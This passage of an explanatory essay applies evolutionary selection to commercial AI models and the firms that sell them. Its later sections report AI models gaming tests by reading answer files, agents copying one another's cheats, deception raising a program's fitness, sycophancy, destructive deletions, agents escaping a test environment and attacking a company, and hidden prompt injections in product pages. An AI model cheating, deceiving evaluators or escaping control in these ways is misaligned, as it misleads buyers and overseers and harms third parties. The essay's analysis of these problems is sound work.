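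Counting the models is harder, because it isn't obvious what counts as one. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organizations. The announcement also names eight other models that Anthropic compared with Fable 5. Five of them were its own, because developers keep selling older and smaller models alongside the newest. If each of the eight firms sold five models, there would be forty.

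There are forty or so types of model, but far more copies are running at any moment. A trained model is a file of numbers, called *parameters*, and a company can load the same file onto as many servers as its customers need. Because the copies of each type are identical, selection can act only on the types.

Two of the four questions about selection are fairly easy to answer for these models. Developers and cloud companies make the copies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, offered Fable 5 on their own services. A model may start temporary helpers for a large job, but the customer pays for them and they stop when the job is done.

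The surplus goes first to the developer, which spends much of its revenue on computing. Based on figures from Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 48 cents in the second. Some of that money trained new models instead of running existing ones, so we can't calculate any particular model's surplus from these figures.

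The other two questions, who chooses what to copy and what the choice rewards, take longer.

### What a new model inherits

When developers train a new generation of model from scratch, they usually start from random parameters. The new model's resemblance to its predecessor therefore has to come from sources other than the predecessor's parameters.

| What passes on | Within the firm | To rivals |
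|---|---|---|
| Code for training and running models | Engineers edit the existing code | If the firm publishes it or somebody leaks it |
| Training data | Staff reuse, clean and extend it | In part, since much of it comes from the public web |
| Methods | Staff remember and record what worked | When staff change jobs or publish |
| Outputs of earlier models | They become training material | Through *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs |
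| Knowledge of what users liked | Complaints, ratings and usage figures | In part, by trying the product |
| Parameters | Kept for updates, mostly dropped for a new generation | Only if the firm releases them |

Developers redesign whatever they think they can improve, such as the network's structure, the mix of data or the exercises used in the last stages of training. They do not have to keep a trait just because the previous model had it.

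The row about users has no real counterpart in biology. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3 Instant, a version of ChatGPT's model, as reflecting user feedback on tone and conversational flow, where problems do not always show up in standard tests. So a trait can pass from one model to the next through a description of it, whereas a dog breeder who wants a trait from a neighbour's dog has to breed from that dog.

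### The career of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o has the best-documented lifecycle of any commercial model, largely because some of its users fought to keep it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reconstructed its history from OpenAI's records. It was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, and for 451 of those days it was the default, the model people got unless they picked another.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Why |
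|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Launched GPT-4o | Its own plans |
| April 2025 | Reversed an update | The updated model flattered users too much |
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o | Its own plans |
| A few days later | Brought GPT-4o back as an option | Users protested |
| September 2025 | Confirmed that some sensitive conversations would switch to another model | Safety |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Few people still chose it |
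| 3 April 2026 | Ended it in business customers' custom versions of ChatGPT | A transition period ran out |

OpenAI made every decision in the table. Users had a visible effect on one of them, in August 2025, and a less visible effect on the retirement, since OpenAI justified it with usage figures.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days around the first removal. In about 13% of them, users described depending on the model for work, and in about 27% they described an attachment to it as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about users in general. Even so, the posts and whatever other feedback OpenAI received were enough to make it reverse the decision within days. When it announced the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said it had heard clear feedback from some paying subscribers,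 who needed more time and preferred the model's warmth.

The second protest was larger and failed. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the retirement in February. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. It also said that feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust their warmth. Many protesters did not accept this. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that nothing else could adequately replace it.

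The figure of 0.1% is weaker evidence about demand than it looks. For the last 190 days people had to seek GPT-4o out, and even then a sensitive conversation might be moved to another model. A seller who sets the default strongly influences what customers appear to want. GPT-4o's usage in 2024 is also weak evidence of demand, since most people who used it then had probably never chosen it.

Even an accurate measure of demand would not have settled the matter, because a firm has reason to count the revenue it would lose by withdrawing a model, and little reason to count everything the model's users pay. Suppose that 100,000 subscribers who each pay $240 a year prefer an old model, and that keeping it costs $5 million a year more than moving them to the new one. Together they pay $24 million a year. If only one in ten would cancel, retiring the model loses $2.4 million and saves $5 million,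 so the firm retires it. The firm would keep the model only if more than about a fifth of these subscribers would cancel. Customers who complain but stay have little influence unless the firm wrongly expects them to leave.

Demand kept GPT-4o available for about six months. It had a more lasting effect on later models, if OpenAI's account of their design is right. Buyers of this kind can preserve a trait even when the model that had it is withdrawn.

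A withdrawn model doesn't necessarily disappear, either. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in August 2025 because withdrawing a model doesn't destroy its file. After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept selling one version to programmers through a separate service. According to Wu, that version dates from November 2024, and OpenAI has not offered a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT's users knew. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept on the programmers' service.

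OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT 190 days after releasing it, on the same day it removed GPT-4o. A model that lasts half a year has been replaced by its own developer, not eliminated through long competition with rivals. Car makers similarly replace last year's model while it is still selling.

### Choosing between firms

Buyers have much more influence over which firm grows than over which of its models continue. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* gives OpenAI's revenue as $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion in the first. Anthropic's rose from roughly $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. If these two firms were the whole market, Anthropic's share would have risen from about 45% to 63% in one quarter.

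Metered pricing probably makes it easier for customers to try rival models. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, with a smaller part from subscriptions. A company that pays by the amount of text processed can test a rival provider at short notice by sending it some of its work.

A small number of businesses, mostly acting through their purchasing departments, have the most influence over which commercial models continue. According to Sacra, just over 11,900 customers supplied $26.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, or 74%, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Large customers spent around $2.2 million each on average and small ones $230, so one large customer brought in as much revenue as nine or ten thousand small ones.

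They can also push prices down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company's securities filing, according to which lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, roughly a tenth less than it would have risen without the cuts.

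### Losses that investors cover

Alchian argued that the firms that survive are those that make positive profits. This criterion is surprisingly awkward to apply to an AI company, even with detailed figures.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing bought on expensive short-term contracts. But without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as investors valued the company more highly.

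These numbers did not mean that Anthropic was at risk of failing. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover $567 million a quarter for more than sixty years.

OpenAI's position was harder to square with Alchian. Its operating loss in the second quarter was $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, so it spent about $2.84 for every dollar that came in. In the model of Cantner and colleagues, firm i grows at the rate λ(p − Cᵢ), where p is the price and Cᵢ its unit cost, and a firm whose costs exceed its prices must shrink. OpenAI's revenue grew by more than a sixth that quarter. The equation needs another term:

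gᵢ = λ(p − Cᵢ) + fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the growth that outside investors pay for. If fᵢ is large enough, a firm can lose money on everything it sells and still take market share from a profitable rival.

Investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic shares in the company's November 2026 public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the opening price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, which is about 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes sense only if buyers expect profits far larger than any the company has earned so far.

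The profit criterion could still hold over a longer period, because investors want their money back and a firm that never makes a profit will eventually run out of people to fund it. Until then, a firm's survival depends on what investors believe about its future profit, so it matters whether markets favor investors with accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley found that this depends on the market. If investors can trade claims on every possible outcome and are equally patient, those with mistaken beliefs lose their wealth to those who are right. If they can't trade claims on every outcome, as is the case with the future of AI, over-optimistic investors may gain a growing share of the wealth. They bid up the price of the assets they like, and sensible investors respond by spending more and saving less.

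Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, asked whether investors would fund firms that keep back more of their earnings than is best for their owners. Some of these firms never fail, whereas every firm that maximizes the value of its payouts eventually does. They can get funding where the going rate of return is lower than the best projects could earn, because an entrepreneur with a good project can offer investors the going rate and run the firm as he likes. After a long time, most of the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profits.

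AI companies favour growth over payouts, but they grow by taking on commitments they must pay even in a bad year, whereas the firms in this model are protected by reserves they can draw on. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is around thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of it falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. If sales keep growing quickly, the commitments will give the company cheaper computing than its short-term contracts do. If sales stall, they will be a much bigger problem than a quarterly loss of half a billion dollars.

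### How well markets pick firms in other industries

Studies of ordinary manufacturing suggest that other markets don't reward the better firm any more reliably than the AI market does. In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied American factories that make nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete and block ice. This uniformity let them measure output in physical units and separate a factory's efficiency from the price it charged. Efficient factories tended to charge less, and new factories charged less than established ones. Both efficiency and demand affected which factories survived, so the market selected for profitability, and a less efficient factory with loyal customers could outlast a more efficient one.

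Giulio Bottazzi and colleagues compared Italian and French manufacturers in 2010 and found only a weak connection between firms' productivity and their growth. If the connection is weak for firms that make physical goods in settled industries, we should be careful about inferring from an AI firm's growth that its models are better. Being the product people have heard of may help ChatGPT as much as having a good model, just as a concrete plant benefits from being the nearest one.

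### Withdrawal by government order

The US government forced the suspension of two models in an afternoon, whereas customers, investors and developers can take months to drop one. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. After the government gave its approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

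The reason for the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic says its own tests found that several less capable models, including some from its competitors, could do the same things, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. If it was right, the order removed one product from the market for an ability that customers could still buy elsewhere.

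Fable 5 came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocks the technique in the report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which customers are unlikely to have asked for. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so that model is used even if no one prefers it.

Other firms adjusted as well. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and received permission for a broad launch in July. An executive order of 2 June had explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that the government created one anyway, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Commerce Secretary's statement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", reported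 in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, supports this reading.

It is harder to say whether the government rewards safety. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework for testing models, so it was unclear which models it covered. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent opinions. There he pointed out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, including in court, and worried that officials might demand political concessions in return for approval. That is speculation about motives, but a regulator with unpublished criteria could select for good safeguards or for good relations with itself, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

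In Darwin's terms, this is methodical selection by someone who never intends to own what they select. Selection also operates between firms, because a developer that loses its best model for three weeks loses customers to competitors that keep theirs.

### Luck and small numbers

The market has only eight firms to select from, or three at the very front. Suppose that the quality of firms' methods follows a bell curve and that the market selects the best. The table gives the winner's expected quality in standard deviations above the average. (About two-thirds of a population that follows a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the average.) In the last column, luck accounts for half of the variation in success.

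| Number of candidates | Quality alone decides | Half of success is luck |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

Selecting one of three firms achieves roughly a quarter of what selecting one of a thousand would, and luck reduces the effect further. A useful trait lost by chance is also more likely to reappear in a large population. When a bacterium with a useful mutation dies by accident, another will soon have the same mutation. If one of three leading firms fails after a bad investment in data centres, its approach to training may be lost too, though more likely a competitor will hire its staff and buy its remaining assets, and some of its methods will survive.

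A developer can compare far more models than the market does. It can train many small versions of a model, try variations on the last stages of training and test them all before customers see any. If a developer compares a thousand candidates and the market then compares eight finished products, most of the selection has already happened, and the developer's tests determined which traits it favoured. Competition between firms still influences selection, because a developer that tests for the wrong things will lose business. But this correction is crude and slow, and it reaches only faults that customers notice.

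Such a small population also makes individual decisions important. Nobody would explain the evolution of beetles by one beetle's decision, but a history of AI models that left out particular decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Commerce Department would miss much of what happened.

### Models that help design their successors

So far engineers have been the main source of variation, but they are handing more of the work to AI models. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, Anthropic's researchers use Fable and Mythos to automate much of their own research. Customers can't do the same, because Fable has safeguards against using it to develop frontier AI. The article argues that the best current model becomes the key tool for building the next one, which makes access to it a strategic asset.

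A model that helps its developer's researchers is valuable even if it is never sold. Suppose that two firms start level, and that one improves its models by 10% a quarter while the other, whose researchers have a better model to help them, improves its models by 15%. After two years the second is 43% ahead. The second firm might reasonably keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one, even if that slightly reduces revenue. Customers then influence the models they can buy, but have much less influence over the model that matters most for the next generation, because its most important customer is in effect the developer itself.

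Heredity could also become stronger. When a model writes training code, produces training data and helps grade the results, it can pass on habits to its successor in several new ways, without anyone choosing those habits. An engineer who admires a model's warmth has to work out how to reproduce it, but a quirk in how the model judges research could be passed on without anyone noticing it. Engineers could still test for quirks they had thought of.

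People at the company still approve the training of a new model, pay for the computers and decide whether to release the result, so this is still breeder selection rather than machines breeding by themselves. But if models propose how to train their successors and also evaluate the results, people keep only the final decision, and the value of that decision depends on whether anyone can evaluate the new models independently. Lenat could check EURISKO's rules by looking at what they had done overnight, and it still took him a while to discover why rule H59 had such a good score.

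## What human and machine buyers reward

EURISKO's rule H59 earned a top rating by looking useful, and a model that helps design its successor could pass on the same habit. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what might happen if this continued for many generations. In the model, AIs design their descendants, and people decide how much computing each one gets. Buyers in an ordinary market are in a similar position, because they allocate resources without seeing everything the machines do. Buyers must therefore be able to tell good service from something that merely looks like it for market selection to favour machines that serve people.

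### A tree of programs

An AI can completely rewrite its successor, so Harris, of University College London, replaced the small random mutations of biological models with a tree of programs. Each program branches to the ones it might design, each with a certain probability. Changes go only one way, because no program reappears further along the tree. People can't control which designs a program proposes, but they control the computers, and the model defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing they allot to its descendants.

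Let yₘ(t) be the quantity of program m in generation t, let fₘ be its fitness, and let Qₙₘ be the probability that m designs program n. Then

yₙ(t+1) = Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

A program that does well itself can still design poor successors. To measure success over the long run, Harris defines the *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the total quantity of its descendants s generations later. The lineage exponent is

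gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is the average factor by which the line multiplies in each generation, over a very long run.

Suppose program A gets three units of computing for its descendants, but all of those descendants get only 1.1 units each. Program B and all of its descendants get 1.2. After one generation, A's line is two and a half times as large as B's, but B's line overtakes it in the twelfth. A's lineage exponent is 1.1 despite its large first generation, while B's is 1.2. A developer who kept the program with the best results today would keep A.

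Fitness need not rise over time in this model, since each program might design a slightly worse one. Harris adds two assumptions to guarantee that average fitness approaches the highest level any program can reach. The first is that fitness has a ceiling, and the second is that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only reproduce itself unchanged. Locked copies of a good program keep multiplying at the same rate however badly the redesigns turn out. A developer who keeps the files of old models has something similar to locked copies, as long as somebody keeps paying to run them.

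### Deception that adds to fitness

Harris then divides fitness into two parts, one from being useful and the other from deceiving or manipulating whoever allots the computing. If usefulness can add up to 7 units of fitness and deception up to 3, and some programs can come close to both maximums at once, the highest reachable fitness is 10 and average fitness approaches it. Since usefulness can add no more than 7, the average can approach 10 only if nearly all programs become about as useful and as deceptive as they can be.

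The result changes if deception reduces usefulness. Suppose the best honest program earns 7 units, while a program that puts some of its effort into deception earns only 5 for usefulness. The deceptive program wins if deception brings in another 3, for a total of 8, but loses if it brings in only 1.5. Inspection can therefore be worth having even when it misses a lot of deception, because it only has to keep the gain from deception below the loss in usefulness.

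The theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't estimate how many generations it would take to get there. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, any merging of separate lines, and any reaction by the programs to what people do. Developers of commercial models constantly borrow from one another, through distillation and through staff who change jobs, so his assumption of separate branches is probably the least realistic part of the model. An average can also hide a disaster, because a single program could do irreparable harm even if nearly all the others were close to the maximum.

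### Tests instead of opinions

As a remedy, Harris suggests objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that nobody's opinion affects which programs multiply. He does not expect this to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI satisfies a test without doing the intended job. He claims only that it would remove any advantage a program could gain by fooling human judges.

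Reward hacking is common enough to be a serious problem for the remedy. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 security challenges, each of which required obtaining a hidden piece of text. On average the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the challenges honestly. They passed the others by cheating, for example by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files. Stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

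A test like this can select the wrong model. A model that honestly solved 35% of the challenges would lose to one that solved 26% and passed another 15% by cheating. If someone notices the cheating, the test's designer can cut off internet access and run the test again, whereas nobody can remove a human judge's fondness for praise. But once people audit the results and disqualify cheats, a model that hides its cheating from the auditors does better than one that cheats openly, so even an objective test then selects for deceiving people.

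Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without inheriting it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

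When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Harris's tree doesn't include this kind of copying. If one line of programs discovers a cheat and the others can see it, removing that line may not remove the cheat.

### Training on what customers choose

Many services have no objective test. A sales pitch or campaign speech, for example, can be judged only by whether it worked on its audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models that learn from such audiences. They named the paper after an essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value.

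El and Zou, both at Stanford University, used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a real product from Amazon's electronics category. Twenty simulated customers, each with a different personality, compared the pitches and explained their preferences. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. The other two tasks worked the same way, with campaign statements for voters and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful throughout.

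Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for faults. The table gives results for the second version of the training. If training had no effect, a model would win 50% of comparisons with its untrained version.

| Task and fault | Model | Comparisons won after training | Messages with the fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
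| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Faults became more common in five of these six cases. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. One typical false pitch, generated after training, advertised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch hadn't specified the material.

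The paper's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic than the table does. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 percentage points in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. That is about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence of a real increase, since the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024.

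The false claims also explain little of the success. Even if all of Llama's misleading pitches had won their comparisons, they could account for only about 1.3 of the 5.9 points it gained. For Qwen's posts, the figure is 2.4 of 7.5. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many falsehoods, most of the gain came from something else, such as livelier writing, and the falsehoods came along with it. If so, a developer could filter out the false pitches and keep most of the extra sales. But the market can't be relied on to make sellers do this, since those who don't filter lose very little.

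The results depend somewhat on how the audience is simulated. When El and Zou described its members by age, education and income instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but disinformation in the elections task did not change on average.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. These people never received a product. A real customer would find that the case wasn't silicone and perhaps return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrication this way, which is roughly how Miller and Drexler expected wary buyers to keep sellers honest. This works for watch cases, but in one of the social media posts the model changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, and hardly any reader would have reason to discover the change.

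### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger version of this experiment on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted.

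The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the new signal had weakened its primary one, and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users who describe a hopeless business plan may be pleased to hear that it is brilliant, and any rating they give comes long before they find out that the plan doesn't work. But the buttons were probably not the only cause. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to cause the flattery.

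Before the release, a few of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but they had been asked to concentrate on tone and style. OpenAI had also tried the update on some of its users, who liked it, and it gave their reaction more weight than the testers' doubts.

Users' approval had helped to cause the problem, but complaints from other users then led OpenAI to begin withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. The reactions differed partly because someone who presses a button judges one answer, whereas the people who complained had noticed a pattern, and a very obvious one. A model that flattered its users a little less might have kept its good ratings and drawn no complaints, and it would have come closer to the gentle steering of customers that Moravec predicted.

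The episode is better evidence about how developers use customers' reactions than about what customers will pay for. Customers pay nothing to press a thumbs-up button, and OpenAI reversed the update too quickly to show whether flattery would have gained or lost subscribers. Some users clearly valued the model's warmth, however, since they fought the model's retirement the following year.

### Whether honest agents sell better

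If buyers punish bad behaviour, they should avoid agents that cheat, but until recently they had little independent information about which agents do. In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test and gives results for many of the 20 models tested. Each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with repeated runs.

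| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures are uncertain enough that the order of the best models means little (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

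OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, and both companies' revenue was growing quickly in 2026, but this is weak evidence that honest agents sell better. The two companies' latest revenue figures end in September or earlier, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November. Sales may also lead to honesty rather than the reverse, because a rich company can afford to work on both ability and good behaviour. A better test would be whether customers leave Gemini 3.8 Flash for similarly priced models now that its result is public, but it is too early to know.

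Developers seem to select against cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and all of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Bad publicity may have helped. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Five months later, OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, though the table can't show whether pressure from customers, regulation or embarrassment contributed more to that result.

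Users notice some misbehaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. In 622 of them the agent did something destructive, such as deleting files, and 328 concern sycophancy. Only 217 concern reward hacking and 45 concern tampering with tests. Gray Swan's results suggest that the more likely reason for these lower counts is that users overlook most of the cheating, because a successful cheat looks like a finished job. Agents may instead cheat less often than they break things.

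How much cheating buyers overlook can decide which agent they buy. Suppose one agent charges $1 per task and cheats 1% of the time, while another charges 20 cents and cheats 60% of the time. If each instance of cheating costs the buyer $5 in later repairs, the first agent really costs $1.05 per task and the second $3.20. But if the buyer traces only one cheat in ten back to the agent that caused it, the second appears to cost only 50 cents. The buyer has to trace more than about 27% of the cheating for the first agent to look cheaper.

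That threshold may become harder to reach. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that the monitor may have missed some. AISI expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model could then cheat as often as before and lose fewer customers for it.

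Even a buyer who notices everything an agent does wrong may not object if the harm falls on someone else. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. This harmed the other team, but the person who gave the order got the space they had asked for.

### Machines as customers

GPT-4o-mini played all of El and Zou's simulated customers. For sales, at least, they were a good substitute for people. They preferred the trained Llama pitches 55.9% of the time, and people preferred them 56.2% of the time. El and Zou point out that simulated customers would be an even better substitute if people sent AI agents to shop for them, because the real customers would then be models too. Human salesmen have never been able to rehearse on a copy of the next customer, but a seller could then rent the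 model that its customers' agents use and practise a pitch on it ten thousand times.

Machine buyers could also be better than people at detecting false claims. An agent can compare a pitch with the manufacturer's specifications and read every review without getting bored. An agent that did this for the watch case would have found no support for the claim about silicone.

In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues tested language models for bias, using a method adapted from research on discrimination by employers. They asked the models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models, to choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films from short descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the item that a language model had described. Human judges showed a weaker preference for the machine's text,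 so better writing probably explains only part of the effect. The models in the study are old by now, and newer ones may differ.

A bias like this puts pressure on sellers as well as buyers. Suppose two shops share 10,000 sales equally and earn $5 on each, and shopping agents choose a machine-written description 60% of the time. The first shop to use one gains 1,000 sales, worth $5,000, without changing its products. When the second shop does the same, each is back to 5,000 sales. Both have to pay for AI writing, as Butler's mill owners had to pay for their looms, and only the seller of the AI is better off.

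Also in 2025, researchers at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents could come close to the best possible purchases when the search for suitable businesses worked perfectly, but they did much worse as the number of options grew. They also had a strong tendency to take the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. In such a market, businesses that replied quickly would grow and better businesses that replied slowly would close, although no customer had asked for speed.

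Some businesses in the simulation also tried to manipulate the buyers, with methods ranging from fake credentials to hidden instructions. The customers' models differed widely in how well they resisted. Gray Swan has since found equally large differences among newer models. In its tests of *indirect prompt injection*, attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads while working, as a dishonest seller might do in a product page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a report by TechCrunch, gives the results. At least one of 15 attacks worked on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, but on Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time. Google's models did better here than in the cheating test, so a buyer who wants an honest agent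 that sellers can't hijack may have to compromise.

### When the agent's own bias decides

A shopping agent passes on its owner's wishes as long as those wishes determine what it buys. The agent picks the offer with the highest v + b, where v is what the offer is worth to the owner minus its price, and b is the extra weight the agent gives it for reasons the owner doesn't share, such as the style of its description.

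Suppose that one pair of headphones is worth $50 to the owner and another $47, and that the agent's taste in prose counts for $5 in favour of the second. The agent buys the second pair. If that pair were worth only $40, the agent would buy the first. The bias therefore changes the purchase only when offers are nearly equal. Although the owner loses just $3 in this example, the bias decides which seller gets the sale. Competition makes the problem worse, because rivals copy one another's products until they differ in little except the things the agent is biased about.

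Sellers will also spend their money where it has the most effect. If a dollar spent on better sound raises v by $1 and a dollar spent on the description raises b by $3, they will spend it on the description. The agent's bias then influences which headphones sellers make as well as which ones its owner gets. By this point the agent has partly replaced the owner as the selector, even though every purchase uses the owner's money and follows the owner's instructions.

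Human shoppers have biases too, but they don't all have the same ones. If half of them like blue boxes and half like red, neither colour gains. A million agents that run on one model may all slightly prefer blue, and the seller with the blue box would then win every close decision.

Owners can partly protect themselves by giving instructions that leave less room for the agent's taste, such as a maximum price, a size or a delivery date. They can also switch agents, which subjects the shopping agents themselves to market selection. But an owner can judge only the product that arrives and cannot know about a better one that the agent passed over. The agent's developer may have little incentive to disclose it, especially if sellers pay for a good position.

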